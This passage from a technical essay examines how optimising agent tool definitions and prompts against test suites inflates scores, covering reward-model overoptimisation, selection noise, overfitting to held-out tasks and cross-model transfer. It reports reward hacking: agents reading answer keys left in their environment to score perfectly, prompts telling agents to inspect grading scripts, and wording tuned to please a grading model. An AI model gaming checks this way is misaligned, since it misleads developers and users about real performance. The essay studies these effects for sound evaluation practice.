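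*Embedded Agency* recommends this formula for the regressional kind, which it calls the easiest to beat: "just use Bayes!" A developer who discounts the winning score this way won't be disappointed on average. Under these assumptions, selection still helps, since 72% is better than 70%. It can do harm if the rewrites are worse on average than the original description. For example, a winner with a true pass rate of 72% would replace an original that had a true rate of 75% but an unlucky score.

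The calculation assumes that each candidate's errors are independent, but all 20 descriptions usually face the same 50 tasks. If those tasks are unusually easy, every score rises and the ranking stays the same. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates can change the ranking. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, this part is half as large (the square root of 1 − 0.75), and the best of the 20 descriptions scores about 76% instead of 82%. Descriptions that differ by a few words will often pass and fail the same tasks, so their errors may correlate even more strongly. The shared error can still make every score several points too high or too low, which matters when a developer quotes the pass rate as a forecast.

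An optimiser that reads the failures can make the effect larger than calculated. The 20 descriptions in the example were written without knowledge of the tasks, so their scores came from luck alone. A rewriting model that has seen which training tasks failed, and why, can write text that fits those tasks in particular, as in the measured cases of overfitting.

### When the target falls

This kind of noise makes a developer too optimistic, but it doesn't explain how a definition could get steadily worse as its score rises. The best-known measurement of such a decline concerns *reward models*, which score a language model's answers. Developers train a reward model on comparisons so that its scores predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They can then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

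Gao and colleagues studied what happens when developers take this too far. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on its choices. They then optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights to raise the proxy score, and best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the weights unchanged and keeps whichever of the model's *n* answers has the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

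To measure how much optimisation had taken place, they used the KL divergence, which expresses (in units called nats) how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. With *d* as its square root, the gain in gold score under best-of-*n* closely followed

gain = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and has vanished by *d* = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000. Under reinforcement learning the gain followed *d*(α − β log *d*). Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training comparisons led to higher gold scores and less of a decline.

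The noise formula above implies that the gold score should rise whenever the proxy score does. The gold score fell instead, so Gao and colleagues concluded that something else was involved. They expected it to be mainly the extremal variant, in which the optimised answers no longer resemble those the proxy learned from. They did not expect the adversarial variant, because they considered their 2022 models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. That assumption is now out of date. In the optimisation loops that Wahi ran in 2026, agents got perfect scores by reading answer keys left in their environment, and the true pass rate was 68% when the measured rate was 100%.

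A decline can also come from random errors that are occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the case in which the metric is the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect. If very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, and more common than very large values of the goal, the top scores come mostly from error, and the metric and goal are negatively correlated among those scores. The sampling error of a pass rate is close to normal, so it does not cause this decline, but grader bugs can. If one wording in several hundred happens to make the grader accept everything, a long enough search will find it and rank it first.

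Later measurements have extended the result to other methods, but these all optimise model weights or answers, not tool definitions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes work in which reward models that reason before scoring did better than answer-only models on validation tasks, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once developers optimised against them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall an inevitable property of a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-*n*, though this can't be true for every proxy. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the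 Task* that a proxy that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly, so selecting by it still picks the best answer however many there are to choose from.

The most careful recent study asks how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly with

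√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence. The reasoning resembles the calculation for the 20 descriptions. *M* comparisons carry information about at most 2*M* answers, and the best of 2*M* normal draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows with the square root of log *M*. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the ceiling by only about 41%, and optimising beyond what the data support adds risk without adding benefit. If something similar holds for tool definitions, a suite of 50 tasks runs out of useful information early, and further rounds of rewriting mostly fit its peculiarities.

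*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows how quickly the decline can begin. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476 in the training of a legal-reasoning model, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. After training, accuracy on a pool of 320 examples was 43 points lower than before. The logged KL divergence at step 45 is only about 0.007, which, if measured over whole answers, could change accuracy by at most 6 points. The log probably records an average per token, or else chance accounts for much of the 17-point drop. In either case, the figure isn't comparable with those of Gao and colleagues.

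### Whether text edits are too weak to matter

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that it applies to tool definitions, because rewriting a description doesn't change the model's weights. The argument has four premises: the harm grows with how far optimisation shifts the agent's behaviour, a few sentences shift it only slightly, an optimiser tries dozens of wordings rather than thousands, and the grader is reliable near the starting point. If all four hold, the optimiser stops while usefulness is still rising.

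This has some merit. Picking the best of 20 independent drafts shifts the distribution of descriptions about 2 nats from the rewriting model's default, whereas the best-of-*n* experiments of Gao and colleagues went to about 10. In the Netflix study, editing descriptions alone did not significantly change success in simulated customer service.

The premise about the number of wordings holds for a single round but less well for a loop, because each round starts from the last winner and small steps can add up. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) gave GEPA two budgets of 200 runs to improve an agent's system prompt, but did not let it change the tool definitions. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195.

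Wahi distinguishes limits on the text from limits on behaviour, noting that a one-line edit can change behaviour a great deal while a long addition changes it little. He cites a prompt from his own production work that used vocabulary a grading model tended to accept. The share of explanations the model accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The drop in tool calls on Netflix's internal servers also shows that edited descriptions can change what an agent does.

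The sceptic's weakest premise is that the grader is reliable near the starting point. Wahi tests this premise in a small numerical model with five possible outputs and an average true score that starts at 0.31. One method, a rough stand-in for a limited prompt, can shift the outputs' probabilities only in a restricted way, while best-of-*n* can pick out any single output. When the grader overrates rare, poor outputs, the restriction helps, and the limited method ends with a true score of 0.60 while best-of-*n* falls towards 0.10. When the grader overrates the most common output, the limited method ends with a true score of 0.04 while its proxy score reaches 0.87. Because the numbers were chosen, the model can't show which case is typical of real prompts, but it does show that weak optimisation is safe only if the grader's mistakes are hard to reach.

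Some mistakes in tool definitions are very easy to reach. Agents already make needless calls sometimes, and a grader that ignores them will reward any sentence that makes them more frequent. The sampling gap doesn't depend on distance, since 20 equally good descriptions produced a spurious 12-point gain. The sceptic's argument is therefore more convincing for rare, elaborate exploits than for overuse and descriptions that win by luck.

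An experiment like that of Gao and colleagues could settle much of the dispute. Developers would run an optimiser on a set of tool definitions for far more rounds than usual and keep every version. They would score each version with the ordinary grader on the suite, on fresh tasks from the same source, and on a sample of real requests with other models and tools. People, or a much more thorough grader that the optimiser never sees, would then rate the same runs on everything that matters to users, including needless calls. Developers would also compare the agent's behaviour on a fixed set of requests to measure how much each version had changed it. If the thorough ratings kept rising with the pass rate over hundreds of rounds, the sceptic would be right about that range of optimisation. If they levelled off or fell, developers would know at which round to stop. None of the tool-definition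 studies described so far reports such a curve, and Wahi says that his own prompt cases don't provide one either.

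## Overfitting to the evaluation tasks, including the held-out ones

Overfitting in the usual sense, a sampling gap that grows during optimisation, can come about in three ways:

- *Absorption*: the optimiser reads the failed training tasks and writes their details into the definition, such as a name, a file path or a turn of phrase.
- *Selection*: the developer keeps the best of several candidates on a small validation set, as in the earlier calculation with 20 descriptions.
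- *Reuse*: people or models look at the held-out results between rounds and act on them, until the held-out tasks serve as validation tasks.

Absorbing details of the training tasks into a tool definition inflates its training score. Validation tasks can be used to detect this if they don't share those details. Selecting definitions by their validation scores inflates the validation score of the one selected, which can be detected with held-out tasks. Reusing the held-out tasks to choose between definitions inflates the held-out score too, and the suite then has no other tasks that could be used to detect the error.

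Microsoft's study of skill descriptions offers some evidence on text that agents use to choose a skill. The other measurements below, all from 2026, concern system prompts, task prompts and whole agent programs. A system prompt can run to thousands of words, so an optimiser has more room to add details from the evaluation tasks than it does in a tool description. Overfitting through selection and reuse doesn't depend on the length of the text.

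### Microsoft's two suspect skills

In Microsoft's office agent, the loop rewrote the descriptions of only two of the nine skills. One retrieves a company's internal knowledge and the other draws up work-back plans, which are schedules that count back from a deadline. In both cases the training score rose steeply:

| Skill | F1 on training queries, before and after | F1 on test cases, before and after | F1 on test cases, hand-tuned text |
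|---|---|---|---|
| Internal knowledge | 58.1% → 88.9% | 77.1% → 81.0% | 79.4% |
| Work-back plans | 66.7% → 94.7% | 78.3% → 79.7% | 79.4% |

Zhou and colleagues treat these gains of 30.8 and 28.1 points as overfitting. They write that neither description beat the hand-tuned version on the test cases, but their results table puts the two descriptions 1.6 and 0.3 points above it. Repeated runs varied by about 0.8 points, so the 0.3-point lead is a tie and the 1.6-point lead may be a small win.

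The training and test columns also seem to use different scales, so the contrast between 30 points in training and a point or two in the test is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks. The training score covers one skill. The test score appears to cover the whole agent, since the hand-tuned figure is 79.4% whichever skill is tested. If all nine skills counted equally, rises of 30.8 and 28.1 points in single skills would lift the agent's average by 3.4 and 3.1 points. The test scores rose from the initial descriptions by 3.9 points for internal knowledge and 1.4 for planning. By this rough estimate, the internal-knowledge gain carried over in full and the planning gain by almost half. The estimate can't rule out overfitting, because the skills don't have equal weight and changing one description also changes which queries reach the others. Separate test scores for each skill would settle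 the question.

Zhou and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure three times. Each time, the agent scored lower with the internal-knowledge skill than with it switched off, by 1.9 to 3.7 points. But the two measurements used different sets of test cases, and the researchers warn against comparing the scores directly.

The paper offers two possible reasons why the two descriptions may have overfit. One is that the skills overlap with others. Internal knowledge includes facts about people, which a separate people-search skill also covers, and a work-back plan looks much like a status report. No general wording can separate two skills that could both serve a query, so a rewrite can raise the training score only by fitting individual queries. The other reason is a shortage of examples. The skills had between 10 and 119 positive training queries each, and at the lower end a single query can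 move the score by several points. A developer would have to redraw the boundary between overlapping skills, but could simply collect more queries for a skill that has too few.

On ToolBench, the same method shows little sign of overfitting. Zhou and colleagues optimised 48 tools with 40 training queries each and tested them on up to 100 other queries per tool. The tools that gained most in training also tended to gain most on the other queries, with a rank correlation of 0.66 (1 would mean an identical order). Only 2 of the 48 looked overfitted, which the researchers define as gaining more than 20 points in training and less than 5 on the other queries.

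That cut-off can miss overfitting, since a tool that gained 19 points in training and nothing on other queries would pass. ToolBench's original descriptions were also thin, so the optimiser could add many general facts, which carry over to new queries. The result is good evidence that absorption is rare while a description still lacks basic information, but weaker evidence about descriptions that already contain what the agent needs.

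### Details of the training tasks in the text

Sometimes the absorbed details are plainly visible. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 automatically checked tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Wang and colleagues gave each of three optimisers 200 runs to improve the same agent on 12 of the hard tasks with a 15-minute time limit. They then tested the resulting agents on those tasks and on 10 other hard tasks with a 30-minute limit, running every task twice.

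GEPA could change only the system prompt. Meta Harness edited the code around the model. RELAI-VCL could edit prompt, tools and code, and rejected any change that broke a task the agent could already do. Wang and colleagues work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of successful runs, with the last column found by subtraction:

| Agent | 12 tuning tasks, of 24 runs | 10 new tasks, of 20 runs |
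|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 15 (62.5%) | 10 (50%) |
| GEPA | 17 (70.8%) | 7 (35%) |
| Meta Harness | 16 (66.7%) | 14 (70%) |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 (79.2%) | 13 (65%) |

GEPA's agent did better than the original on the tasks used to tune it and worse on the rest. Over all 22 tasks it passed 54.5% of its runs, compared with 56.8% for the original. A difference of three runs in twenty could easily be chance. The prompt is stronger evidence of overfitting, because it contains three "lessons", each headed with the name of a tuning task, that list exact file paths, error messages and fixes. The one for a web-server task gives the folder where the test looks for a page.

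GEPA then received another 200 runs, with the 10 new tasks included. It kept the three lessons, added two more of the same kind, and passed 72.7% of the runs across all 22 tasks. No unseen tasks were left, so 72.7% is a training score.

The web-server lesson also includes advice to inspect the script that will check the agent's work. RELAI-VCL added similar but more general advice to look for tests and checking scripts and work out what they require. This could raise scores throughout the benchmark, including on new tasks, without helping someone whose work comes without a checking script. Such overfitting would be hard to notice because the advice names no task. A gain on new tasks from the same benchmark may therefore not extend to work outside it.

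Detail that an optimiser copies from its training tasks into a prompt doesn't always help. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to optimise the two system prompts of an agent that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. A report that answers the question wrongly scores 0. Any other report scores at most 1, depending mainly on whether the cited pages exist, concern the claim and support it. The optimiser read 24 training tasks, and nearly half the length of the winning prompts was an answer key for those tasks, which included source addresses and several wrong answers.

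The key had no measurable benefit. On the questions it answered, the new prompts scored 0.090 above the originals, about the same as their gain of 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics. Lumer and colleagues also wrote 96 new questions about the training topics. On these, the gain was 0.071 for topics that the key covered and 0.154 for topics that it didn't.

A likely reason is that the agent hardly needed the answers. On the training questions it passed the check for a correct answer 92% of the time with either version, and lost most of its marks because its sources didn't support its claims. A memorised answer helps only when the agent would fail without it, as can happen with an exact file path on Terminal-Bench. In a tool definition, the risk is probably greatest when a task depends on one hard-to-guess value, such as a project code, that the optimiser can copy from a failed run.

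### Winners chosen on two dozen tasks

For the research agent, the choice of the winner did more to inflate the score than the answer key. GEPA had produced six rewrites, and it kept the one that scored best on 24 validation tasks:

| Tasks | Original prompts | Winning prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 validation tasks | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.202 |
| 500 held-out tasks | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |

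A developer who reported only the validation score would have overstated the gain on held-out tasks by a factor of more than two and a half. The answer key probably didn't cause this gap, because the validation tasks shared no topics with the training tasks. Lumer and colleagues attribute it to selection on a small set with a noisy grader, and the size of the gap is consistent with that. The spread of their 500 results implies a standard error of about 0.065 for a gain measured on 24 tasks. If the six rewrites had been equally good, the highest-scoring one would have overstated its gain by about 0.08 on average, and an overstatement of 0.12 would not have been unusual.

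Two repetitions with different random seeds gave validation gains of 0.290 and 0.147, and held-out gains of 0.130 and 0.112. The agent really improved both times, but the validation gain exceeded the held-out gain by 0.16 in the first repetition and only 0.03 in the second. The gap from one run is therefore a poor guide to how far the held-out gain will fall short of the validation gain in the next.

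Much of the real improvement came from a few rules that a person could have written, such as putting the answer first and attaching one citation to each claim. Lumer and colleagues removed the answer key from the optimised prompts and kept the rules. On 100 held-out tasks, the shortened prompts scored 0.047 higher than the originals, and the full ones scored 0.083 higher. The difference between the two gains is within the range of chance.

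They also tried giving the rewriting model a single overall score instead of comments on each aspect of a report. The validation score still rose, by 0.040, but the held-out score fell by 0.021. Each figure is the average of only two runs, but the result is plausible. An overall score doesn't show why a run scored badly, so the rewriting model has to guess at the cause, and some wrong guesses will raise the validation score by chance.

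Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found a milder version of the same shortfall in prompts for tasks without tools, including legal classification, mathematics and removing personal details from requests. In the 17 runs that ended with a changed prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the validation examples and by 5.2 on held-out ones, about two thirds as much. Their optimiser also read the validation examples from the second round on, so these figures don't separate the effect of absorbing those examples into the prompt from the effect of selecting prompts that scored well on them.

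One of their runs expanded a one-line instruction to decide whether a statement is hearsay into a six-step procedure. The model's score rose from 19 to 24 out of 25 on the validation examples, but only from 35 to 36 out of 49 on the held-out examples, where it corrected seven answers and got six wrong that had been right. The optimiser had been told not to reuse any example it had seen, and a search of the final prompts for copied eight-word passages found only stock phrases. The six steps read like a sensible account of the legal rule, so a developer could not have found the problem by looking for copied text, as they could with GEPA's lessons on Terminal-Bench.

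Whole agent programs can overfit in the same way. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) let coding agents rewrite other agents' prompts, tools and control code. In one run on competition mathematics, the score rose from 0.78 to 0.92 on 60 validation problems, but it showed no such rise on 486 test problems and fell on the training problems.

### Ten rounds with the same held-out tasks

Held-out tasks exposed these problems because they had played no part in the search. Suppose a team uses an optimiser to revise the description of its calendar tool over ten rounds. The optimiser sees only training tasks. After each round, the team runs the new version on 50 held-out tasks to check progress, and keeps the version if it beats the best so far.

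| Round | Change to the description | Held-out tasks passed, of 50 | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (original text) | 30 | Takes this as the starting point |
| 1 | States the date format | 33 | Keeps it |
| 2 | Adds two examples | 31 | Discards it |
| 3 | Puts the sentences in a new order | 35 | Keeps it |
| 4 | Shortens the text | 32 | Discards it |
| 5 | Adds a warning about time zones | 30 | Discards it and reads the failed held-out tasks |
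| 6 | Mentions all-day events, which two of those tasks involve | 36 | Keeps it |
| 7 | Rephrases the opening | 34 | Discards it |
| 8 | Tries another rewriting model | 33 | Discards it |
| 9 | Replaces several verbs | 38 | Keeps it |
| 10 | Merges two sentences | 35 | Discards it |

The team reports a pass rate of 76% on held-out tasks, up from 60%. Suppose the original would pass 60% of an unlimited supply of fresh tasks, and every later version 66%. The real gain is then 6 points, all from the date format in round 1. The other 10 points, about what the selection calculation predicts for 50 tasks, come from taking the highest of ten noisy scores.

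In round 5, a person added details from the held-out tasks to the tool definition. The score would have drifted upwards even without this, because every decision to keep or discard a version passes a little information from the held-out tasks to the definition, even if nobody reads the tasks.

Each of the team's checks was reasonable, and the optimiser never touched the held-out tasks. Someone who saw only the final 76% could not tell it from a clean measurement. An optimiser that can open files might also read the held-out tasks without anyone noticing. Ursekar and colleagues built VeRO partly to prevent this, by blocking the coding agent's access to the test data and limiting how often it can run an evaluation.

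Some published results include no final measurement on separate tasks. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that take several steps of research to answer, and its official test set is private. Ursekar and colleagues chose the best version of each agent on 87 GAIA questions and reported its score on the same 87. They explain that splitting the remaining questions three ways would have left sets too small to be useful. In their Terminal-Bench experiment, they used all 89 tasks for both tuning and reporting, and the best of three runs raised the number of passes from 27 to 33. These scores are fair measures of what the optimiser achieved on those tasks, but they don't show how the agents would do on others.

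Mitra and Mahmud tested how much exposure to test examples can raise a score. Accuracy on the test was 95.3% when their optimiser received test examples as feedback and 73.4% when it did not. Both figures are consistent with a test of 64 items, with 61 and 47 correct answers. Receiving the examples is much greater exposure than receiving the single score per round in the invented log, so 22 points is closer to an upper limit than to a typical effect. Milder exposure also occurs in published work. Mitra and Mahmud cite Trace2Policy, a method for refining written decision rules, whose developers report a round of refinement that used errors from held-out items.

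The jump in this diagnostic also contrasts with the research agent's result, where having the answer key didn't help. If the task was a yes-or-no classification, like the hearsay test, a note on how to treat a certain kind of case changes the answer directly. The research agent had to find and cite good sources whether or not it knew the answer.

### When users make the requests on the list

A description that lists the suite's typical requests is harder to judge. Suppose the calendar tool's new description says to use it for finding a free hour, moving an appointment or checking for a clash, and these are exactly the tasks in the suite. The optimiser has clearly taken them from the training tasks. But if users make the same requests, the list is useful guidance on when to call the tool, which OpenAI and Anthropic ask developers to provide.

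Whether the description is overfitted therefore depends on the requests that arrive after release, and reading the text alone can't decide it. Say that the list raises the pass rate from 70% to 95% on the requests it names. On other calendar requests the rate falls from 70% to 65%, because the agent now takes some of them to be outside the tool's scope. If listed requests make up a share *s* of the total, the overall pass rate changes by

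25*s* − 5(1 − *s*) points,

which is positive whenever *s* is more than one sixth.

| Share of requests on the list | Old description | New description |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (the suite) | 70% | 89% |
| 40% | 70% | 77% |
| 10% | 70% | 68% |

If 40% of real requests are on the list, the company should adopt the new description for its 7-point gain, but should not tell anyone to expect 89%. If only 10% are on the list, the same description does harm, even though its suite score is the same. Calling the description overfitted in both cases would hide the difference between a good definition with an inflated score and a bad definition.

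What a tool definition takes from the tasks also matters. A kind of request, such as finding a free hour, remains a good reason to call the tool whoever asks, but a particular answer is good only until the facts change. Lumer and colleagues expect the pressure to memorise to be strongest in narrow fields where the same names keep coming up. They point out that in a field that rarely changes, a memorised answer keeps scoring well until the facts change. Users then get a wrong answer, while the score on the old tasks stays the same. A detail of the grader, like the folder in GEPA's web-server lesson, never helps anyone whose work the grader doesn't check. A developer can sort many doubtful sentences by asking whether they would still help if the request contained other names and dates.

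A company that tunes an internal tool on a representative sample of its employees' requests has good reason to expect similar requests next month. The publisher of a public MCP server usually doesn't know which agents will connect to it or what their users will ask. Its list of typical requests is therefore a guess, and a high score on tasks written to match the list is not evidence that the guess is right.

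### Whether the problem is small or well hidden

The held-out measurements are reasonable evidence that overfitting is only a nuisance. The research agent improved on 500 unseen tasks in all three runs. In Mitra and Mahmud's study, 12 runs raised accuracy on the validation examples. Nine also raised it on the held-out examples, and the other three each got one fewer held-out example right. A developer who adopted the top-scoring version would usually have got an improvement, though a smaller one than its score suggested. Guo and colleagues' rewriting model improved descriptions of tools that were absent from its training data, so it can't have learned the tasks used to test them.

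Longer optimisation has not clearly lowered scores either. Ursekar and colleagues let a coding agent evaluate its changes between 2 and 32 times. Scores on the mathematics test stayed flat across this range, and scores in simulated retail customer service rose from 0.412 to 0.528. On GAIA, the score rose to 0.195 at 8 evaluations and was 0.170 at 32, but the drop is only about two of the 87 questions.

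The opposing view is that held-out tasks usually come from the same source as the training tasks and share their peculiarities, so a good result on them is to be expected. In VeRO, for example, a coding agent tried to improve a simple research agent that had four tools and a 25-line prompt, using GAIA questions for practice. In one run, it added a tool that verifies answers in several steps. Accuracy rose by 5.75 points (five questions) on 87 other GAIA questions, but fell by 17.8 points (8 of 45 questions) on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. According to Ursekar and colleagues, the new tool helped the agent combine several facts but added needless work on simple questions.

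A test on held-out GAIA questions would have supported the change, however many questions the developers had held out. The loss on SimpleQA, which is a setting gap, comes from a single run that the paper picked out as a warning. The run shows that a clean held-out gain on one kind of question can come with a larger loss on another, but not how common such losses are.

The way developers build test suites can hide such a gap. Anthropic's loop and Play2Prompt generate both the tasks and the definitions. A language model also produced the tool calls that count as correct in ToolBench, and Zhou and colleagues did not check each one by hand. A model that writes both the tasks and the definitions may favour the same words in each. It might call a meeting a "calendar event" in both, whereas a user types "am I free thurs". The matching words make the right tool easier to pick. If the same model also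 wrote the held-out tasks, they contain the same words, and the gain appears to carry over to them.

The size of this effect is unknown because none of the studies discussed here measured it. Developers could measure it by scoring the old and new definitions on three sets of tasks: one from the model that wrote the definitions, one from an unrelated model and one from real users. If the new definitions improved scores equally on all three, shared authorship would not be a serious concern.

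The evidence that overfitting is a small problem is stronger, but it only covers performance on new tasks from the same source. When developers choose the best version using a few dozen tasks, the studies suggest that between a third and three fifths of the apparent gain disappears on such tasks. Developers who trust the apparent gain will therefore greatly overestimate the improvement, but the version they choose is rarely worse than the original. Short tool descriptions have little room for memorised answers, so absorption may well matter less for them than it did for GEPA's long prompts. This evidence doesn't show whether the tasks resemble what users ask. The ToolBench correlation of 0.66 would be the same if every query, training and held-out, differed from real requests in the same way.

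## Definitions fitted to one model or one set of tools

A test suite normally runs with one model and one list of tools, and the held-out tasks use the same ones. The developer therefore learns only which definition works best for that model with those tools. The ranking of definitions can reverse with another model or another list, which would be a setting gap.

### Names chosen by the model that reads them

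Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, set out to fit tool definitions to a model on purpose. They worked mainly with models of up to 8 billion parameters, which often call tools that don't exist. If a tool on the list has an unfamiliar name, a small model may write a more usual name instead, and the call fails. Their method, PA-Tool, renames tools and parameters and leaves the descriptions alone:

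1. The model that will use the tool reads its description and proposes a name, 32 times, with some randomness.
2. For each proposal, a program counts how many of the others are nearly identical. Two names count as nearly identical if the number of single-character edits between them is at most a fifth of the length of the longest proposal.
3. The proposal with the most near-copies becomes the new name.

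PA-Tool assumes that a model keeps producing slight variants of names that appeared often in its training data. For a tool called `DietTool`, PA-Tool picked `diet_insights`, although `diet_tracker` was the most frequent single proposal. It uses no task results when it picks a name, so it can't memorise the answers to a test suite, but it does fit the name to the model.

Tool names greatly affect how well these models choose tools. On RoTBench, a test of tool choice, Llama 3.1-8B picked the right tool in 58.1% of cases with the ordinary names. This fell to 31.9% when the names were replaced with reversed or random strings and the descriptions stayed the same. With PA-Tool's names, it was 68.6%.

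To find out whether the names carry over, Lee and colleagues gave two Llama models the names that other models had chosen. They used MetaTool, a benchmark with 199 tools. One of its tests asks the model to choose between tools with overlapping functions, and another checks whether it recognises that no tool on the list fits:

| Source of the names | Llama 3.1-8B, similar tools | Llama 3.1-8B, no tool fits | Llama 3.2-3B, similar tools | Llama 3.2-3B, no tool fits |
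|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% | 53.5% | 55.0% | 43.6% |
| The model itself | 70.4% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 60.6% |
| The other Llama model | 69.2% | 51.2% | 63.3% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 54.1% | 61.6% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.9% | 54.7% | 58.4% | 67.6% |
| Two software engineers | 69.3% | 63.5% | 58.6% | 55.2% |

On similar tools, the 8B model kept more than four fifths of its gain with names from other models. The 3B model kept about three quarters of its gain with names from the other Llama model, but only a third with names from Qwen2.5-3B.

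The results for requests that no tool fits are stranger. The 8B model lost almost all of its gain with borrowed names, while the 3B model did better with borrowed names than with its own. Lee and colleagues suggest that this kind of test is more sensitive to whether the names suit the model, which explains the 8B model's result but not the 3B model's. Instability may be part of the reason. When they varied the number of proposals or the amount of randomness, the 3B model's score with its own names ranged from 52.5% to 64.6%. The 8B model's score stayed between 62% and 67%, so its loss with borrowed names is harder to attribute to instability.

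Much of the benefit doesn't seem specific to any model, since the engineers' names gave the 8B model most of its gain on both tests. Three people with software experience compared the original names with those chosen by Llama 3.1-8B, without knowing which were which. They found the new name easier to understand in 52% of their judgements and the original in 10%. `Figlet`, for example, had become the clearer `ascii_converter`. On similar tools, though, the 3B model gained three times as much from its own names as from the engineers', so part of its gain seems specific to that model. Larger models showed smaller gains on average, and Llama 3.3-70B did slightly worse on four of eight measures.

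### EasyTool's prompts and a newer agent

A definition can also suit a model that is no longer in use. This may be why EasyTool's condensed descriptions did worse than the originals when Guo and colleagues tested them with GPT-4.1 on StableToolBench. On the benchmark's hardest group of queries, the agent completed 41.4% of the steps with EasyTool's descriptions and 50.7% with the originals. On one group of single-step queries, the figures were 67.4% and 73.0%.

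Guo and colleagues blame EasyTool's prompts, which its developers had tuned by hand for ChatGPT and Vicuna-30B. In their view, the prompts reflect what helped those models, so every description written with them has the same bias. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, and another of their results counts against it. On RestBench, which covers a film database and Spotify, the same newer agent did better on all four measures with EasyTool's descriptions than with the originals. For instance, it fully solved 43.2% of the Spotify queries with EasyTool's descriptions and 34.9% with the originals.

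The age of the prompts alone can't explain both results. The agent chose among 40 or 54 tools on RestBench, but only about five on StableToolBench. Short descriptions may help an agent tell dozens of tools apart, but deprive it of useful detail when there are only five. This is a guess, and other differences between the suites could matter as much. Running ChatGPT and GPT-4.1 on the same queries with the same descriptions would show how much the choice of model affects the results.

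Lee and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the model. They had four small models each write short tool descriptions following EasyTool's principles, then tested each model on similar tools. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 5.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, barely changed for Llama 3.1-8B, and fell by 9.7 points for Llama 3.2-3B. All four models date from 2024, so age doesn't explain the difference. But each model read only its own descriptions, so Llama 3.2-3B may have done worse because it wrote worse ones.

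Guo and colleagues' own rewrites transferred better between models. They gave the same Trace-Free+ descriptions to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on both parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model writes the right call. All six scores rose, by between 0.3 and 2.4 points. The smallest rise is about four of 1,390 test items, so the six gains together are stronger evidence than any one alone. They suggest patterns that recur across tools also help more than one model.

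### What carries over from prompts and skills

Studies of optimised prompts cover more models than studies of tool definitions do, and their results are less consistent. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), a geometry prompt optimised on DeepSeek-V3 raised that model's accuracy from 62.5% to 97.0%. The same prompt raised accuracy by 3 percentage points for Llama 3.3-70B and 9 for GPT-4.1. On a few other tasks, the optimised prompt did worse than the initial one. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 49 cases in which a model received a prompt optimised for another model. Accuracy on chess puzzles rose in 31 cases, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

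*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports the least encouraging figures. It tested 11 models on whether one statement follows from another, and system prompts optimised for one model lowered the others' accuracy by 1.4 points on average. The paper's explanation is that a prompt adapted to one model's failures doesn't generally fix another's. Tool definitions could have a similar problem. For example, Anthropic's fix for Claude's habit of adding "2025" to web searches would do nothing for a model without that habit.

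Skills transferred better between models in *GraphSkillEvo* (2026). Skills optimised with the small GPT-5.4-nano improved the larger GPT-5.4's results on all three benchmarks compared with using no skill. On spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 71.8 with one of these skills and 69.4 with a skill optimised on GPT-5.4 itself. However, the no-skill baseline is a low bar, and the two models belong to the same family.

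In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a stronger, 30-billion-parameter model had more success with tools written by a trained 4-billion-parameter model than with tools it had written itself. But the smaller model wrote both the tools and their descriptions, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of wording.

These studies suggest that facts and procedures carry over to other models fairly well, but corrections of one model's habits carry over much less. An optimiser that reads failed runs will produce both kinds of text, and scoring text by the original model's pass rate gives both kinds equal credit.

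### Rules that newer models no longer needed

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) discusses what happens when a model is replaced. In July 2026 the company reported that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

One old rule was that the agent should write no comments in code by default. Earlier models had often written incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted that the rule would be wrong for some users and complicated code. Under the new prompt, the agent should write code that matches the comments, naming and style around it. Rules like the old one had also come to conflict with users' requests and instructions in skills, and the model had to work out which to follow.

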